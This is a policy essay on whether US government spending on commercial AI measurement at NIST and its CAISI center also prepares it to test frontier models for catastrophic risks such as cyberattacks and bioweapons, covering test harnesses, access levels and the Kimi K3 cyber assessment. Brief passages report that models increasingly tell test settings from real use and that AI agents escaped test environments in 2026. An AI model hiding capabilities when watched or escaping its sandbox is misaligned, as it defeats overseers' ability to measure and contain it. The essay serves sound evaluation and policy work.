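# Does commercial AI measurement prepare governments to test for catastrophic risk?

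## What is commercial AI measurement, and what does catastrophic-risk testing need?

Commercial AI measurement is testing meant to help firms build, sell, buy or adopt AI. For example, a hospital choosing between two systems that read scans wants figures measured the same way for both, and a public laboratory can supply them. Catastrophic-risk testing examines whether an AI system could cause or enable mass harm, such as through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. One argument in AI policy is that government spending on commercial measurement also prepares governments for it, because the spending builds institutions, expert staff, test software and legal authority that catastrophic-risk testing can also use.

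The United States is the natural place to examine the argument because it gave both jobs to one agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops tests and technical guidance but does not regulate. A small center within NIST tests advanced AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order renamed AI "super intelligence" across the government (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). CAISI is the most convenient label for all three periods because most of the center's published evaluations carry that name.

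### Performance, interoperability and conformity

Performance testing measures how well a system does a task. For a language model this usually means a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that software gives the model before scoring its answers. CAISI runs benchmarks in software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics. It has also drafted guidance for other testers, which it released for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026 NIST unveiled a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it would grade models on exclusive data.

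Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to work together. For example, one firm's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, might have to book a meeting in another firm's calendar program. An interoperability test would check whether the request goes through and whether the calendar program recognizes the agent's permissions. Interoperability is one goal of a NIST initiative on agents, along with security and wide adoption.

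Conformity assessment means checking, by test, inspection or certification, that a product meets a stated standard. AI has few mature examples, partly because many of the necessary standards do not exist yet. The nearest case at NIST is its deepfake program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, which aims to produce a guideline for forensic examiners and a voluntary benchmark for validating detection tools for use in court. A laboratory could then check a tool against a stated requirement, although nobody would have to submit a tool for testing.

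Commercial AI measurement does take harm into account. A January 2026 NIST report lists reducing harm and increasing public trust among the goals of AI standards, along with innovation and competition. But the typical harm in commercial measurement comes from a product that fails its user, which is a different problem from a model that works perfectly for a user with bad intentions.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

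A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do a specific harmful thing when someone tries hard to make it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

A test of whether a language model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon begins with a threat model, which describes the person the testers are worried about. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, this person has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, can question a commercial model repeatedly, and has no laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) excludes people with no technical training, on the ground that they could not act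 on the model's guidance, and experts, on the ground that they could plan an attack without it. On this reasoning, safety policy should focus on the people a model newly enables. The reasoning is defensible, but the choice partly determines the result, because the score would not change if a model saved a skilled team months of work. Excluding experts also assumes that they have little to gain. Research cited in the *Singapore Consensus* casts some doubt on that assumption, because leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols.

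Testers also need more access to the model than the public has. The public version's safeguards refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its answers, although the developer may give them a version that does not refuse. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives a full view of them and lets testers train the model further. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability (a false negative). It also makes a leak more harmful, because testers may learn how to get around the model's safeguards, which an attacker would want to know.

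Access also includes time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the private safety lab Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. Some assessments run for more than 20 working days, which leaves time to design new tests and fix faulty ones.

Once testers have access to a model, they use prompts, tools or extra training to try to bring out the most it can do. This is called elicitation, and how much effort is enough depends on the threat model. If a real attacker would work harder than the testers did, a low score offers little reassurance. Developers do not always make this connection in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, gave one company 50% on this criterion because its policy listed standard elicitation techniques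 without relating them to what potential attackers could do.

Scoring requires specialists who can tell whether a plausible-looking laboratory procedure would work and can write a rubric, a marking scheme that other judges, sometimes other AI models, can apply. A more direct method is the uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. CAISI published draft practices for these studies on November 24, 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is the new official term for AI).

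Finally, someone has to act on the result. A developer may set a threshold in advance and promise stronger safeguards if a model crosses it. Developers can also act on evidence that falls well short of proof. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), multiple companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

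A cyber test from July 2026 contained most of these steps. CAISI and UK AISI had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their system-level safeguards disabled so that the testers could measure their maximal capability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, NIST concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directed it to and gave it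 a way in.

The assessment left out the decision step. NIST released it four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and did not specify a score that should have delayed publication.

Even a complete test supports only a limited conclusion. *FUSE* defines dangerous capability as the potential for harm, distinct from realized harm, which also depends on who uses the model, where, and behind what filters. A reassuring result can also be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst case.

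| | Commercial measurement | Catastrophic-risk testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system work well, fit with other systems and meet the standard? | Could the system cause or enable mass harm if someone tried hard? |
| Who wants the answer | Developers, buyers, standards bodies | Governments, security agencies, developers' safety staff |
| Does the developer gain from a high score? | Yes, it helps sales | Usually not; it can bring delay, added safeguards and scrutiny |
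| Secrecy needed | Modest: hidden test answers, some trade secrets | High: unreleased models, ways around safeguards, knowledge of weapons |
| Cost of a wrong answer | A bad purchase or a failed product, sometimes an injured user | A dangerous model in use, possibly beyond recall |

The developer's incentive affects daily work more than its place in the table suggests. Developers want high scores on performance tests and will gladly supply the best prompts and settings, but a low score is more convenient for them on a dangerous-capability test, so outside testers have to work out the best prompts and settings themselves. Cyber tests are a partial exception because a model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders, so a high score can also help advertise the model.

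### What risk testing needs from the four assets

The argument for commercial measurement depends on four assets it is supposed to build: institutions, expert staff, test harnesses and legal authority. An asset's carry-over is the share of it that catastrophic-risk testing can use, which depends on what that testing requires.

An institution here means a body with a budget, a mandate and settled relations with developers and other agencies. Risk testing needs one that companies will trust with unreleased models, that security agencies will trust with sensitive knowledge, and that is free to report unfavorable findings about a product. CAISI partly fits this description. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government and to lead unclassified evaluations of national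 security risks. It has to work with other departments for classified knowledge.

Catastrophic-risk testing needs staff who between them understand both AI measurement and the fields in which a model could cause serious harm. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* sought software engineers, AI researchers and measurement scientists, along with experts in cyber operations, biosecurity and structural biology. Commercial measurement provides steady work for the engineers and measurement scientists, but it has much less need for people who can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

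A test harness is software that gives a model tasks, runs its actions in an isolated environment, scores the results and keeps a log. Much of this is the same whether the task is to repair a flaw in a program or to exploit one. Risk testing needs stricter isolation, because the model may use real attack techniques. It also has to allow very long attempts; the limit in the Kimi K3 network test was 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Finally, risk testing needs new or secret questions, because a model trained on the questions can score well without the underlying ability.

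Full legal authority would let a government require access to a model, information about it and enough time to test it, and delay or restrict its release. CAISI instead works by voluntary agreement. Its memoranda of understanding give it privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the developers' terms of service so that its staff may try to break the safeguards. Developers can withhold both the access and the waiver by declining to sign, and signing does not commit them to act on CAISI's findings.

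### One agency with both portfolios

On March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) briefed its advisory committee on all of its AI work, including both commercial measurement and testing relevant to catastrophic risk. The slides list CAISI's five areas of focus as the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. They don't mention catastrophic risk by name, but it falls under CAISI's testing program, which assesses models for dual-use capabilities (useful for both civilian and hostile purposes) in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. CAISI also chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, whose members include the departments responsible for defense, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes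 of Health.

The same briefing also covers much commercial work. NIST was planning roundtables on barriers to adoption in healthcare, finance and education, and pilot projects to raise productivity in manufacturing and cybersecurity. It was also preparing "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies to develop, on AI testing and on the documentation of models and datasets. Much of the agenda came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which names NIST in more than 25 of its recommended actions. The slides show that one agency holds both portfolios, but they give no budget or headcount for either, so it is unclear which receives more money or staff.

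In practice the two portfolios overlap. CAISI tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, for instance by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, and it built a replica of Google's office software to run these tests. The results are as useful to a company about to give an agent access to its email as they are to a security agency. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the institute's security work is meant both to inform governments about risk and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. CAISI has also agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. NIST published the cyber results for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the same report as the results for software engineering, science and mathematics.

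Uplift studies are perhaps the clearest case of overlap. CAISI's December 2025 list of projects includes them as a way to measure productivity, and a March 2026 agreement between NIST and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working with private data, also mentions productivity uplift. The same basic design, in which one group uses a model and another works without it, can test whether the model helps office workers write reports or helps novices plan an attack. The attack study needs a threat model, specialists to judge the results and much tighter security.

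## What exactly does the argument claim, and who makes it?

The argument for commercial measurement usually turns up in pieces, in testimony to Congress or in a line of a policy plan. Put together, the pieces amount to five premises:

1. Governments will pay for commercial measurement even when their officials doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk.
2. That spending builds the four assets: institutions, expert staff, test harnesses and legal authority.
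3. Enough of each asset carries over to catastrophic-risk testing.
4. Governments can convert the assets fast enough, which means before the harm that the tests are supposed to catch.
5. The money would not otherwise have gone to catastrophic-risk testing.

Premise 5 is easy to miss. If a legislature moves $10 million from a team that tests models for biological weapons risk to a benchmark program, the government may end up less prepared than before, even if the program trains good engineers and produces reusable software. The premise does not hold everywhere, since Britain pays for risk testing directly through UK AISI.

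Recent American politics gives premise 1 mixed support. At a House hearing in January 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, praised NIST and CAISI's work on measuring AI models as "something that can be used across all industries", Government Executive (2026) reported. He also welcomed the replacement of the AI Safety Institute with CAISI and wanted NIST to focus on "advanced scientific metrology" (the science of measurement), according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). So the administration was comfortable defending the center's measurement work even after removing "safety" from its name.

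Officials have praised this work more readily than they have funded it. At the same hearing, Representative Haley Stevens pointed to a proposed $325 million cut to NIST's fiscal year 2026 budget. NIST had already lost staff in early 2025, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. Kratsios agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Jay Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). These statements show support for CAISI, but they are weaker evidence that it will get the money.

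### Weak, middle and strong versions

People who accept the argument can mean quite different things by it. The weak version is that a government that has paid for commercial measurement is somewhat better prepared than one that has spent nothing. This requires only premises 2 and 3, and they need to hold for only one of the assets, so a single reusable test harness would make it true. The weak version is hard to deny, but it gives a government little guidance about what to fund.

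The middle version is that commercial measurement shortens the delay between a decision to test for catastrophic risk and the first credible results. For this to be true, premises 2 and 3 must hold for whichever asset takes longest to build, because saving time on the others does not make the first test happen sooner. Premise 4 must also hold, because a shorter delay is of little use if the danger arrives before the results. If premises 1 and 5 hold too, the shorter delay is a reason to spend money.

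The strong version of the argument is that commercial measurement can replace direct funding. A government could pay for work on benchmarks and product standards now, and convert that work to testing for catastrophic risk if the risk ever looked serious. This version needs all five premises, some in a demanding form. Almost everything would have to carry over, including the expertise to judge advice about pathogens and the power to examine unreleased models. The government would also have to finish the conversion in whatever warning time it had.

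The strong version also undermines premise 5. A legislature that believes the strong version has a reason to move money from risk testing to commercial measurement. If it does, that money would otherwise have gone to risk testing. Supporters of the strong version therefore also need to show either that a dollar of commercial measurement buys as much preparation as a dollar spent directly on risk testing, or that the benefits to trade make up the difference.

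### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how the versions differ. Suppose a government starting from nothing needs 18 months to set up a testing institution, 15 to hire expert staff, 6 to build test harnesses and 24 to get legal access to models. A commercial measurement program would cut the first three figures to 3, 9 and 2 months. Legal access would still take 24 months, assuming that running benchmarks doesn't give anyone the power to demand an unreleased model.

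If all four jobs can proceed in parallel, the government is ready when the slowest one finishes. The commercial program saves 15 months on the institution, 6 on staff and 4 on software, but the slowest job takes 24 months with or without it, so the first test happens no sooner.

Suppose instead that the government can hire staff only once the institution exists. Those two jobs then take 33 months if the government starts from nothing, or 12 if it has the commercial program. With the program, legal access becomes the slowest job at 24 months, so the total falls by nine months to 24. If a new law also cut legal access to 4 months, the total would fall to 12.

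The table adds the case in which the government passes the law but has no commercial program.

| Months until the government is ready | All jobs in parallel | Staff hired after the institution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program nor law | 24 | 33 |
| Commercial program only | 24 | 24 |
| Access law only | 18 | 33 |
| Both | 9 | 12 |

In the right-hand column, the law alone saves no time, the program alone saves 9 months, and the two together save 21. A supporter of the middle version therefore has good reason to want an access law too, because the law makes the program far more valuable. Adding up the months saved on each asset is misleading because the order of the work matters as much as the savings.

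A government also has to consider how likely it is to need the tests and how else it could have spent the money. Suppose that spending the same budget directly on risk testing would have cut the wait from 33 months to 12, saving 21 months, compared with 9 for the commercial program. If the chance of ever needing the tests is 10%, the expected savings are 2.1 months for direct spending and 0.9 months for the commercial program.

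Unlike direct spending, the commercial program is useful even if nobody ever needs the tests. Suppose its benefits to trade are worth $50 million, and each month of earlier readiness is worth $100 million if the tests are needed. Suppose also that the commercial program makes governments ready 9 months earlier, and direct spending 21 months earlier. At a 10% chance of needing the tests, the commercial program is worth $140 million and direct spending $210 million. At a 2% chance, the commercial program is worth more, at $68 million compared with $42 million. The break-even point is a little above 4%. In general, commercial measurement is worth more when its benefits to trade exceed the chance of needing the tests, times the value of a month, times the extra months that direct spending would save.

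That comparison assumes the government would otherwise have spent the money on risk testing, which premise 5 denies. If there was only a one-in-four chance of that, the commercial program displaces an expected 5.25 months of savings (a quarter of 21) and provides 9, so it comes out ahead even without the benefits to trade. If the chance was above about 43%, the program falls behind on readiness, and only the benefits to trade could make up for that. Much of the dispute over the argument is therefore about what a finance ministry or a congressional committee would have done with the money.

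### Who says something close to it

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is the closest early statement of the argument. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. They wanted governments to do much of the work of measuring AI themselves, partly for the reasons in premise 2. The work would teach public employees to analyze increasingly advanced technology, and governments could reuse the infrastructure for different purposes. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, some of them plainly commercial, such as finding better ways to assess computer vision so that firms could apply it sooner. They expected the pilots to build the expertise for "more ambitious projects" and make funding easier to win. One use they had in mind was early warning of risks.

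They also had an example of reuse in Gender Shades, a 2018 project that built on a dataset and methods NIST had developed earlier. It found that facial analysis systems sold by several companies performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. This supports premise 3, though only for a harm that testers could find by trying out products already on sale.

Whittlestone and Clark did not extend this argument to catastrophic-risk testing. They expected governments to examine what an ordinary customer could buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' information. Dangerous-capability tests usually need such access. They also did not think that just any measurement would serve the purpose. They predicted that if governments did nothing, private funders would pay for measurements that suited "narrow commercial interests".

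The Trump administration has addressed both commercial measurement and risk testing but has not connected them. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the section on an "AI evaluations ecosystem" treats evaluations as the way industry assesses performance and reliability. It recommends guidelines for federal agencies that test their own systems, research on the science of measurement, meetings at least twice a year to share methods, and testbeds where researchers can try out new systems and bring them to market. It also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which is the closest the section comes to legal authority.

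Testing for mass harm appears 12 pages later, under diplomacy and security, where the White House asks CAISI to lead evaluations of the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also wants federal agencies, including NIST and CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. The plan contains no claim that the commercial work will help with this testing, though one could infer it because CAISI has a part in both. If anything, the plan weakens premise 5, because an administration hostile to the language of AI safety still asked for national security testing directly and immediately.

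The request had led CAISI to publish assessments of three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) by August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The Wilson Center took these as evidence of a working evaluation function, but found no public record of how agencies used the findings in purchasing or other decisions.

Industry groups came closer to joining the two purposes when they backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would authorize CAISI in law. In endorsements released by Senator Young's office (*Future of AI Innovation*, 2026), the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, praised in one sentence both NIST's ability to develop the benchmarks AI development needs and its expertise in assessing national security risks. It also complained that UK AISI had ten times the staff and funding.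 Austin Carson, who founded the policy group SeedAI, described the bill's testbeds, research challenges and authorization of CAISI as "connective tissue" between government, industry and researchers that would "compound over decades".

Carson's remark sums up well the idea that institutions gain value over time, but it is about American leadership in AI. The suggestion that the same institutions could later test for catastrophic risk is again an inference. Endorsements of a bill are also weak evidence, because they are meant to help it pass.

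Jake Taylor has more direct experience, having helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023. Taylor is now chief executive of Axiomatic AI and so has a commercial interest in how the government tests AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for CAISI to publish a public tier of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. The public tier would begin with biodefense, child safety and the provenance of synthetic material, subjects on which NIST's consortium of outside organizations already has working groups. Federal agencies could then require sellers to show how their systems did on the public tests.

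Taylor's precedent is FIPS 140, a federal standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. NIST has run a program to validate modules against the standard since 1995, and Taylor credits the program with building the market for trustworthy modules. Under this argument, federal purchasing would create commercial demand for tests that include biodefense, so commercial measurement and testing for catastrophic risk would grow together.

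Taylor's account of 2023 gives less support to the strong version. The consortium succeeded, with more than 200 organizations at launch, but the evaluation team had "neither the funding nor the access" it needed to work inside and alongside the leading AI developers. This resembles the calculation above, in which a government builds the institution quickly and then waits for access. Taylor's remedy includes direct funding from Congress for teams placed with the developers, which would be unnecessary if the strong version were true.

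A separate group of writers would rely on insurers. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay, argues for insurance, standards and audits as a way to make AI secure while companies continue to build and adopt it. Its authors' company, AIUC, sells all three (Fortune, 2025). Two of them and another co-author explain the reasoning in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They argue that insurers want firms to adopt AI because adoption gives insurers a new market, and want to measure its risks accurately because their profits depend on it. Insurers therefore have reason to pay for standards, safety research and audits.

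If this is right, private money could pay for some of the work that premise 1 assigns to governments. But an insurer cares about the losses it might have to pay, and a catastrophe could exceed the limit of any policy or bankrupt the insurer, so its tests need not cover the worst cases. Insurers have also been slow to take on this role. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes them as excluding AI risk from coverage instead of setting standards for it. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria in a common test of whether a risk is insurable and strains five more.

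### Why it appeals to people who disagree about the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Yet their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends more technical expertise in government as one of several "no regret" policies, which build the capacity to deal with AI risks even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI's impact.

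This is close to the logic of premise 1, and it comes from people who doubt the risk. It is not support for dangerous-capability tests, because Narayanan and Kapoor also think that methods that depend on identifying risks before deployment are poorly suited to AI. They put more weight on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. The idea that trade benchmarks are a good way to build the expertise is also an inference.

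Kapoor and Narayanan later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk, with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The two groups agreed that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the safety of the most advanced systems and that governments need the expertise to follow AI's progress. They thought governments could also help evaluate models, especially where national security is involved. They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which is a reason to support commercial measurement. The Institute for Law & AI, whose comments on the Action Plan stress security risks, likewise welcomed the plan's evaluations ecosystem and CAISI's work on standards.

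The calculation helps to explain this agreement. Someone who puts the chance of needing catastrophic-risk tests at 2% can support commercial measurement for its trade benefits and treat any preparation for those tests as a bonus. Someone who puts the chance at 10% or more can support it for the preparation, particularly if nobody is offering to fund the tests directly. But with the same invented numbers, they would disagree about a budget that could fund either commercial measurement or risk testing, because the more worried person would want to spend it on testing. The coalition is therefore stronger when commercial measurement competes with unrelated spending than when it competes with direct testing.

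Broad agreement has not guaranteed action either. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that voluntary evaluations before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare. But they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the risk debate support, such as auditing and transparency. They attributed this to veto points and procedures that have built up over decades and slowed the government, an obstacle that commercial measurement would also face.

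## Can test software and benchmark methods built for products be reused?

Test harnesses look the easiest of the four assets to move from commercial measurement to risk testing, because copying software costs almost nothing. Some parts of a harness, such as the log, need hardly any change for a dangerous-capability test, but others, such as the tasks, must be replaced.

### The parts of a harness

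Suppose a government laboratory has a harness that tests whether AI agents can fix bugs in office software, and a security agency wants to know whether the same agents can break into a company's network.

The laboratory can keep the log almost as it is. A log records the prompts, answers and commands in each attempt, and its format doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do. The laboratory would mainly have to restrict who can read it, since the record of a successful attack shows how to repeat it. The code that connects the harness to different models can also be reused. With UK AISI's *Inspect*, an open-source harness, testers can switch from one company's model to another's by changing the name in a command and supplying an access key.

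Most of the tools can be reused too. Inspect includes tools for running code, editing text, operating a computer and browsing the web, and an agent needs most of these whether it is repairing a program or attacking one. The laboratory would have to add some specialist tools, such as programs that scan a network for open connections. It would also have to reconsider web access. A product test can reasonably allow it because customers' agents can often search the web, but an agent with attack tools and web access could attack real systems.

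The software that manages isolated environments is easier to reuse than the environments themselves. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Inspect can run a model's untrusted code in several systems, including Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox, and testers can add others. The laboratory could therefore replace a lightweight container with a full virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) without changing the rest of the harness. But it would still need a network for the agent to attack. For the Kimi K3 test, experts built one by choosing the machines, planting the vulnerabilities and arranging them into an attack path. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* also mentions that AI agents escaped test environments in 2026, so isolation adequate for testing products may not be adequate for testing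 attacks.

The laboratory would have to replace nearly all of the tasks, because they reflect what customers do rather than what an attacker would do. It could borrow some cybersecurity tasks. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Biological and chemical tasks are harder to borrow, because a good public set could help an attacker.

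Whether the scorer can be reused depends on the subject. A program can check whether an agent has taken control of a server, much as it can check whether a bug fix works, but biology is harder to score automatically. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models on generating biological sequences and ran the results through a series of checks for functional risk. The best AI judge detected only 17.5% of the sequences that passed those checks, so a laboratory that wrote new biology tasks but kept its AI judge could miss most of the dangerous answers.

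A commercial harness is more useful for cyber tests than for biological ones. In cyber tests, most of the software can be reused, and the remaining work is on the environment and the tasks. In biology, the laboratory could reuse the log and the connections to models, but those parts take little work to build.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform NIST unveiled in July 2026, is an example of what a government can build for commercial measurement. Outside organizations give NIST a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on the data and publishes the scores. The data stays hidden so that developers can't train their models on the test.

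NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests. In each of them a model receives text and images and replies in text.

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

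AITE began with these three tests and results from a single model. NIST's road map (2026) has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept very few new tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. The second phase adds more kinds of task, the third increases the numbers, and the fourth continues to expand the program and adapts it to new needs. NIST eventually wants hundreds of fully automated tasks, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part.

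Some of this would help with risk testing. Testers of dangerous capabilities also need hidden questions, and AITE will give NIST practice in taking sensitive data from other organizations and keeping it out of training sets. In its question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified. The road map also sets a goal of enough security to handle operational data in that category. A police force or a power company could then supply realistic material that it would never publish. But the most sensitive questions about weapons rely on classified knowledge, which needs stricter protection.

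AITE would still need a lot of work before it could run a dangerous-capability test. The first tasks require written answers, so they give NIST no practice in isolating an agent that runs commands. The road map has no stage for elicitation, and a model that refuses a request or handles an unfamiliar prompt badly would get a low score. A low score is fair in a product comparison, because a customer would have the same trouble, but in a risk test it could hide the ability the testers are looking for.

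The rules for taking part would also have to change. Developers decide whether to submit a model, and NIST tests submissions in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. A risk test may have to happen before a particular release date, even if the developer would prefer to skip it. NIST also names each model on a public leaderboard. That helps buyers when the test covers genome variants, but attackers could use a leaderboard that ranks models on how much they help with pathogens to choose a model.

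### Inspect went from risk testing to ordinary evaluation

In the best-documented case of reuse, a government built the software and then made it available to companies. UK AISI developed Inspect to test advanced models and released it as open-source software in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection now has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, including tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and work with images and video. Companies can run these as easily as security agencies can, for example when choosing a model for customer service.

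*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mentions Inspect as a source of public benchmarks. The guide is for outside evaluators who will help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. The network itself began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since changed its name and turned to the science of evaluation.

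Private risk testers adopted Inspect too. Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own harness, but switched after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it wrote that it would have less control over the design and might wait longer for new features, and that moving its existing tests could take weeks and introduce bugs. It switched partly because it expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure environments for agents, that would have taken Apollo months to build.

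This history supports premise 3, that enough of each asset carries over, since one harness can serve both purposes. But it weakens the case for paying for commercial harnesses as preparation. A government with no program of its own can download Inspect for free, so a commercial program saves it only the remaining work. UK AISI says that evaluators also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to models, and enough computing power to host the models, and that most teams build these from scratch. It released its playbook to reduce that work as well.

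Software built for risk tests is also probably easier to reuse for product tests than the other way around. An environment that can contain an agent trained to attack networks can also contain one that fixes spreadsheets, although it may be slower and more expensive than the spreadsheet test needs. A government that expects to do both kinds of testing might therefore save money by designing for the risk tests first.

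### Statistics and good practice

Methods of analysis carry over better than most of the software. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions of that kind. Risk testers usually care about generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench.

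The report recommends a technique called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model estimates an ability *a* for each AI system and a difficulty *d* for each question, and assumes that the chance *p* of a correct answer follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*.

A system with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly about 73% of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. The technique is called "mixed" because it treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions, which lets testers generalize beyond the benchmark.

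Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 advanced language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averages but had narrower margins of error. The method requires more assumptions, though testers can check some of them. The distinction between the two kinds of accuracy also matters for rankings. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

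CAISI already uses a related technique in risk testing. NIST reports that, for the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI and UK AISI combined the results of many cyber tasks with an approach based on item response theory, which also estimates abilities and difficulties together. On their scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a model's chance from 10% to about 53%. Kimi K3's score had a wider margin of error than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

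Guidance on running tests carries over less completely. NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. It draws on CAISI's experience of evaluating advanced models with American developers, so it is partly another example of knowledge passing from risk testers to commercial users. The international network based its own guide on this draft, but excluded tests of safeguards and agents, assessments that need specialists, tests of how models tend to behave, and uplift studies. A dangerous-capability test may need most of these, although the network says many of the guide's practices also apply to agents.

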